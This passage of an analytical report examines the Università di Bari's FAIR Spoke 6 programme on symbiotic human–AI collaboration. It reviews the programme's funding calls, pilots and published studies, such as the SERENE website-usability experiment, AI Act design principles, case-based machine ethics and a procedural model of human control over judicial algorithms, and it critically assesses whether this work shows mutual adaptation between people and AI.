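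Other methods reuse an existing model. Transfer learning adapts it to a new task, and domain adaptation adjusts it to data from a different setting, such as another hospital. Bari also asked for ways to condense raw data into summaries that people can interpret. A successful system would need fewer labels and less energy without losing accuracy, though the call set no numerical targets for these.

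The last package, WP6.7, was to provide the computing technology. Half of its money was for very large datasets and fast data streams, and half was for edge computing, which processes data on or near the devices that collect it instead of in a distant data centre. The hard part of edge computing is coordinating thousands of devices that each have little power, memory and storage. A home health monitor that used edge computing could raise an alarm without sending a patient's recordings elsewhere.

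Malerba adds a condition that was not in Bari's call, that efficiency must not weaken a system's ability to collaborate and adapt. The objective on large datasets specifies "innovative" AI but does not require any interaction with people, so it would have fitted almost any AI programme.

### Priorities in the two calls

Computing received the most money in the universities' call, at 24%, and design received the least, at 6%. The call shows only where Bari wanted outside help, and Lanzilotti's laboratory already had expertise in human-centred design, around which the spoke was built. Design is also the only objective without a round sum, so it may have received what was left. The even split of €900,000 between WP6.2, WP6.3 and WP6.4 is better evidence of the spoke's priorities. Those three packages cover the two-way understanding at the centre of Malerba's definition.

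Bari also linked each objective to one of FAIR's "transversal projects", which connected researchers across the spokes. It linked none of them to the project on adjustable autonomy. MUR, the research ministry, describes that project as building systems that understand the limits of their autonomy and ask for human supervision when appropriate.

The later call for companies had a different, single objective, which Università di Bari set in WP6.8, an eighth work package that Malerba's slides omit. The aim was to find out how far symbiotic AI could help solve real-world problems in fields including health, banking and manufacturing. Bari planned two large pilots of up to €294,793.41 each, two medium ones of up to €196,528.94 and four small ones of up to €98,264.47. Companies could develop a use case, test the spoke's technology or host a FAIR researcher for six to nine months.

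The pilots were supposed to take ideas from an early proof of concept to a demonstration in realistic conditions, but the rules reserved 53% of each grant for a feasibility study and 27% for industrial research. That left 20% for testing the prototype, which was less than €20,000 for a small pilot. The companies could draw on the founding members' research, but they had to start before the newly funded universities had produced much, because Bari appointed the judges for the two calls within weeks of each other.

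Bari wanted the pilots to contribute to two of the spoke's performance indicators, the number of prototypes and the creation of benchmark datasets. A company could contribute to both without comparing a person using its system with either the person or the system working alone.

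## What has the spoke published and built?

The published work of Bari's researchers includes an experiment with people, several conceptual frameworks, and models that are mostly ordinary machine learning. Very little of it tests whether a person and a machine adapt to each other, although Malerba wrote in 2025 that the symbiotic vision had found a concrete form in Spoke 6.

### An experiment on website usability

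The spoke's best-documented experiment concerns finding usability problems on websites. In *The fine line between automation and augmentation in website usability evaluation*, Esposito, Desolda and Lanzilotti (2024) asked how much of this task a tool should do for its user. FAIR partly funded Lanzilotti's work on the experiment, and IVU Laboratory lists the paper under WP6.1, the design package.

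Their tool, SERENE, records how a site's visitors type and move the mouse. A neural network uses these records to predict the visitors' emotions from moment to moment. SERENE then points to the parts of a page where visitors seem to feel contempt or other negative emotions, on the assumption that something there is hard to use.

The participants were 99 computer science students who had passed a course in human-computer interaction. They judged images of the home pages of the city of Taranto and the region of Basilicata. The survey software assigned each student at random to one of three displays. One group of 33 saw a written list of page elements that probably had problems. Another 35 saw a heatmap of emotions laid over the page and had to work out the problems from it. The other 31 saw the heatmap with boxes around the likely problems. Esposito and colleagues had already examined both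 pages and agreed on 46 problems, which served as the answer key.

| Average per student | List | Heatmap with boxes | Heatmap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed problems that the student found | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Undisplayed problems that the student found | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Undisplayed problems that the student missed | 28.6 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| Squared error in rating severity | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

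Students with heatmaps found significantly more of the displayed problems. Esposito and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps prompted people to inspect the page themselves. They also report that students with the list missed more of the undisplayed problems, which they take as a sign of overreliance on the automation.

The numbers don't support that second conclusion. The undisplayed problems that students found and missed total 30 for the list and 25 for each heatmap, so the list evidently left out five more problems than each heatmap did. Students found about as many undisplayed problems whichever version they used, so the extra omissions came from the tool, not from students trusting it too much.

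The same imbalance explains part of the heatmaps' main advantage. With 46 problems in the answer key, the list must have shown about 16 and the heatmaps about 21. Students found roughly 9% of the displayed problems with the list and 11% with the heatmaps, a much smaller gap than in the raw counts. Esposito and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might have changed the result.

Students who used the list, however, rated the severity of problems more accurately, and a smaller share of the problems they found were minor. The paper's severity figures are almost certainly shares, because the averages for high, medium and low severity add up to exactly 1 in each group. If so, minor problems made up 15% of what students found with the list and 45–47% with the heatmaps. The paper treats the figures as counts and concludes that all three groups found the same number of serious problems, but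 shares cannot support that conclusion.

The researchers also deliberately marked some harmless uneven margins as a problem. Students in all three groups often reported this false alarm as a real problem, and no display was significantly better than the others at preventing this mistake.

The experiment compares three ways of presenting an AI's output. No group worked without SERENE, and the researchers did not set out to evaluate SERENE by itself, so the results can't show that people and AI together do better than either alone. Esposito (2024), in *Beyond Automation, Toward Symbiosis*, nevertheless told general readers that the study had discovered a "synergy" between human experts and AI, which caught problems that either would miss alone. The participants were students, not experts. The study also didn't test mutual adaptation, because SERENE modelled the emotions of the websites' visitors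 rather than those of the students using it, and the displays didn't change in response to what the students did.

Esposito's 2026 dissertation, *A Human–AI Interaction Model*, comes closer to Malerba's idea. It treats work with AI as a negotiation in which users keep control, share some decisions with the system and influence its behaviour over repeated exchanges. Esposito tested the model in case studies of low, medium and high risk, using both generative AI and older kinds. The dissertation concludes that designers should choose between automation and augmentation according to the task, the user's goals and the risk, rather than prefer either by default. This advice is sensible, and it is hard to reconcile with Malerba's claim that future AI must be symbiotic.

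### Design principles from the AI Act

The spoke's main legal contribution to design is a conceptual review, *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025). It looks for principles to guide designers of symbiotic systems under the AI Act, the European Union law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. FAIR funded Calvano's and Curci's research. Esposito, who also worked on the review, had a doctoral fellowship funded by another PNRR programme and the company Eusoft, so Esposito's dissertation is at most indirectly a FAIR result.

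The team ran five searches of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work from 2022 to 2024. These produced 762 records, or 604 without duplicates, and the team kept 58 papers. They sorted the ideas in these papers into categories, starting from a 2020 Berkman Klein Center report on AI principles and revising the categories as they read. They ended up with four principles, each of which is applied to the imaginary nurse's tool from the previous section in the last column of this table.

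| Principle | What it covers | Applied to a tool that ranks home visits |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explaining outputs and making them possible to interpret | Show the nurse which facts raised a patient's score |
| Fairness | Accurate information and no discrimination | Check whether patients with sparse records rank too low |
| Automation level | Human oversight, or a direct human part in decisions | Decide whether the nurse approves each visit or monitors the list and steps in |
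| Protection | Privacy, safety and security | Restrict access to records and plan for failures and attacks |

The review adds three broader properties: trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability. Calvano and colleagues stress that a system could have all three without being symbiotic.

A designer could use the framework as an agenda for discussion, but it would not settle much. It doesn't specify how good an explanation must be, or what to do when a more private system is also harder to check for discrimination. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they found few technical solutions in the literature, no standard evaluation methods, and little research on the psychology of working with AI.

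A more basic problem is that the principles come from writing about regulation that contains almost nothing about symbiosis. The search that combined "symbiotic AI" with the AI Act returned one record. The review's conclusion mentions mutual learning between the person and the system as an aim, but none of the four principles requires it, so a hospital could satisfy all four with a tool that never adapts to anyone.

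The EU has since amended the Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the four principles, which are too general to depend on those dates. The amended law is a better source than the literature review for the exact legal duties, especially since some of the reviewed papers discussed the Act while it was still a proposal.

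### Learning ethics from cases

The ethics team in WP6.5 wanted something more specific than principles. Lisi and colleagues, whose work FAIR partly funded, reject the idea of a generally ethical machine mainly because ethical principles are abstract and "open-textured", meaning nobody can specify in advance every situation they cover. If programmers give a machine only the principle "respect patients' privacy", for example, it can't deduce whether it may discuss a woman's diagnosis with her daughter.

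Experts do better because they connect a principle to the facts of a particular case. Lisi and colleagues want to collect these connections and use them as working definitions. This approach is better suited to one domain at a time, where a profession already has a code of ethics and experts who can judge the cases.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant tells a patient's daughter the diagnosis without the patient's consent. A doctor judges this unethical, and the machine forms a rule that disclosing a diagnosis to a relative without the patient's consent is wrong. In a later case, the patient is unconscious and her daughter is her legal guardian. The rule forbids disclosure, but the doctor considers disclosure acceptable, so the machine adds an exception for guardians and shows the doctor the new version. The team favours logic programming, which represents knowledge as facts and if–then rules,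 because people can read and correct such rules.

This would be two-way adaptation if the machine also detected, for example, that the doctor had judged two nearly identical cases differently. But in May 2024 the team still had to collect the cases and run the experiments. If the correct answers in the planned test come from the people who judged the cases, a high score would show only that the machine's judgments match theirs. Lisi and colleagues do not say what the machine should learn when those people disagree with one another.

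It is unclear how much of this the team had tested by the end of 2025. Fondazione FAIR's agenda for that December lists a talk by Lisi called "Operationalizing Machine Ethics: From Principles to Practice", a title that suggests progress but does not show that the team had run an experiment.

### Symbiosis as a legal procedure

The legal researchers in WP6.5 approached the problem by looking at how people make decisions. In June 2024, Marra, Pulito and colleagues published *A Procedural Idea of Decision-making in the Context of Symbiotic AI*, another paper partly funded by FAIR. They proposed treating symbiosis as a legal procedure, which governs how people reach a decision without dictating what they should decide. They criticized the AI Act for treating AI as an autonomous product whose outputs influence people, and for neglecting the ways in which people can take an active part in the decision.

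Their central requirement is "significant human control", which they adapted from United Nations debates about autonomous weapons. In their main example, a criminal trial, a judge could consult a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but could not base the decision on it alone. The judge would have to give unusually full reasons, including the criteria behind the program's output, and the parties could check whether the court had used the program correctly. Control could also extend to the scientific theory behind the program and how programmers had turned that theory into code.

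The final decision stays with the human judge, which answers a question that Carnevale and colleagues left open. However, judges may not be able to exercise the control that the procedure gives them. Marra and colleagues concede that full control over a predictive algorithm is difficult in court, and cite existing risk-assessment tools as examples of racial bias and opacity. A judge who doesn't understand the program might write a longer justification and still follow its advice.

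The procedure also involves more oversight than mutual adaptation, since the program would not have to learn anything from the judge. Marra and colleagues have good reason not to treat adaptation as beneficial in itself. They point out that symbiosis in nature can be parasitic, and they give Netflix's recommendations as a possible parallel because such systems can exploit viewers' biases. They call their model "still theoretical" and say it needs a prototype, compliance tests and final validation.

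### Prototypes and applications

Curci's *Designing Symbiotic AI through a Multidisciplinary Framework* gives the clearest account of what happened when Bari's researchers put their principles into practice. It describes a FAIR-funded doctoral project presented in October 2025 and covers three case studies.

In one study, researchers asked ChatGPT, Mistral and Gemini to plan a usability test for a medical system that analyses nasal cells. The models provided very limited help, such as with brainstorming. The team was repeating the study with other models and prompts, which is sensible because language models change quickly.

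Another study produced a neural network that classifies brain scans as healthy or showing a tumour, with 90% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the scans showed tumours. If 80% did, a program that always answered "tumour" would be 80% accurate. More importantly for symbiosis, the published network is an ordinary image classifier, and Curci says that allowing physicians to correct it is future work.

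The remaining study, with the company Lutech, seeks to explain the output of a system that detects Alzheimer's disease. A method called Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the system's classification, and a language model adds a written explanation. Physicians were checking the explanations written by three language models. Their approval would show that the explanations made medical sense, but not that they described how the system reached its classification.

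Less information is available on the projects with more ambitious names. Fondazione FAIR's December 2025 agenda includes a talk by Giovanna Castellano of Bari on "symbiotic" blood pressure estimation from video. The technique detects slight changes in skin colour as blood pulses through the skin, and a neural network estimates the pressure from them. This could spare patients an inflatable cuff, but a patient could sit in front of the camera without interacting with the AI. To make the system symbiotic, the researchers would have to add something, such as a way for a doctor to question a doubtful reading and for the system to learn from the answer.

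The agenda also lists presentations by Martec and Logogramma on SymAIbot, which applies symbiotic AI to industrial robots, and by Planetek Italia on SAI4EO, which applies it to Earth observation. The agenda gives only the titles, so it doesn't show whether the systems worked or adapted to users. Also listed under Spoke 6 is an INFN talk on using AI to collect data from high-energy physics experiments. Judging by its title, the talk had little to do with collaboration between people and AI.

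### Malerba's research papers

Malerba's own recent research is closer to data mining than to the theory of symbiosis. *LUPIN* (Pasquadibisceglie, Appice and Malerba, 2024) uses a language model to predict all the remaining steps of a business process from a text description of the process so far. For example, after a bank has received a loan application and checked the applicant's income, LUPIN might predict that the bank will request more documents, approve the loan and send a contract.

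LUPIN explains its predictions using integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a neutral input to the real one and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each part of the input. In the loan example, it might show that the words "self-employed" made LUPIN more likely to predict a request for documents. Pasquadibisceglie and colleagues compared LUPIN's accuracy with that of several related methods and examined its explanations. The explanations might help an employee decide when to doubt a prediction, but testing that would require a separate experiment with employees.

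FAIR probably supported the paper, since its first author, Pasquadibisceglie, held a post in FAIR's Spoke 6 at the time. The post ran from February 2023 to February 2026, according to a CV that Pasquadibisceglie supplied with a course proposal at Bari.

*SENECA* (Andresini, Appice and Malerba, 2023) is less clearly linked to FAIR, although its method fits WP6.6's aim of reducing hand-labelling. SENECA compares two satellite images of the same place to find what has changed on the ground. It uses transfer learning to apply what it learned from a well-labelled set of images to one with few labels, and active learning to select the examples whose labels would help it most. On five pairs of images from Asia and the United States, both techniques improved accuracy, and SENECA compared well with competing methods. People take part in the active learning only by supplying labels, and they need not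 learn anything from the program.

### Work since the grant

Some of the work has continued past the official end of the grant, mostly through people who were already part of it. Esposito's dissertation dates from 2026, and Pasquadibisceglie's post ran about two months into that year. Bari also has a research area on cybersecurity, coordinated by Antonio Piccinno, who worked on the AI Act review. CRASTE's undated page *Symbiotic AI for Cybersecurity* describes the aim as building explainable systems that help people detect and reduce "social-cyber threats", but lists no results.

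The design group had begun to build a wider research community before the funding ran out. A2ID (2025), a workshop that WP6.1 supported, brought together researchers on AI that assists human decisions in areas such as health and defence. In October 2025, Curci still had to finish the design framework and find out whether designers and developers could use it.

A parallel doctoral project, also supported by a FAIR fellowship, may matter more for testing Malerba's ideas. In *Techniques and Methods to Evaluate Human-Centered Symbiotic AI Systems*, Calvano (2025) set out to develop measures of both the person's and the AI's performance. These could show whether each improves as they work together.
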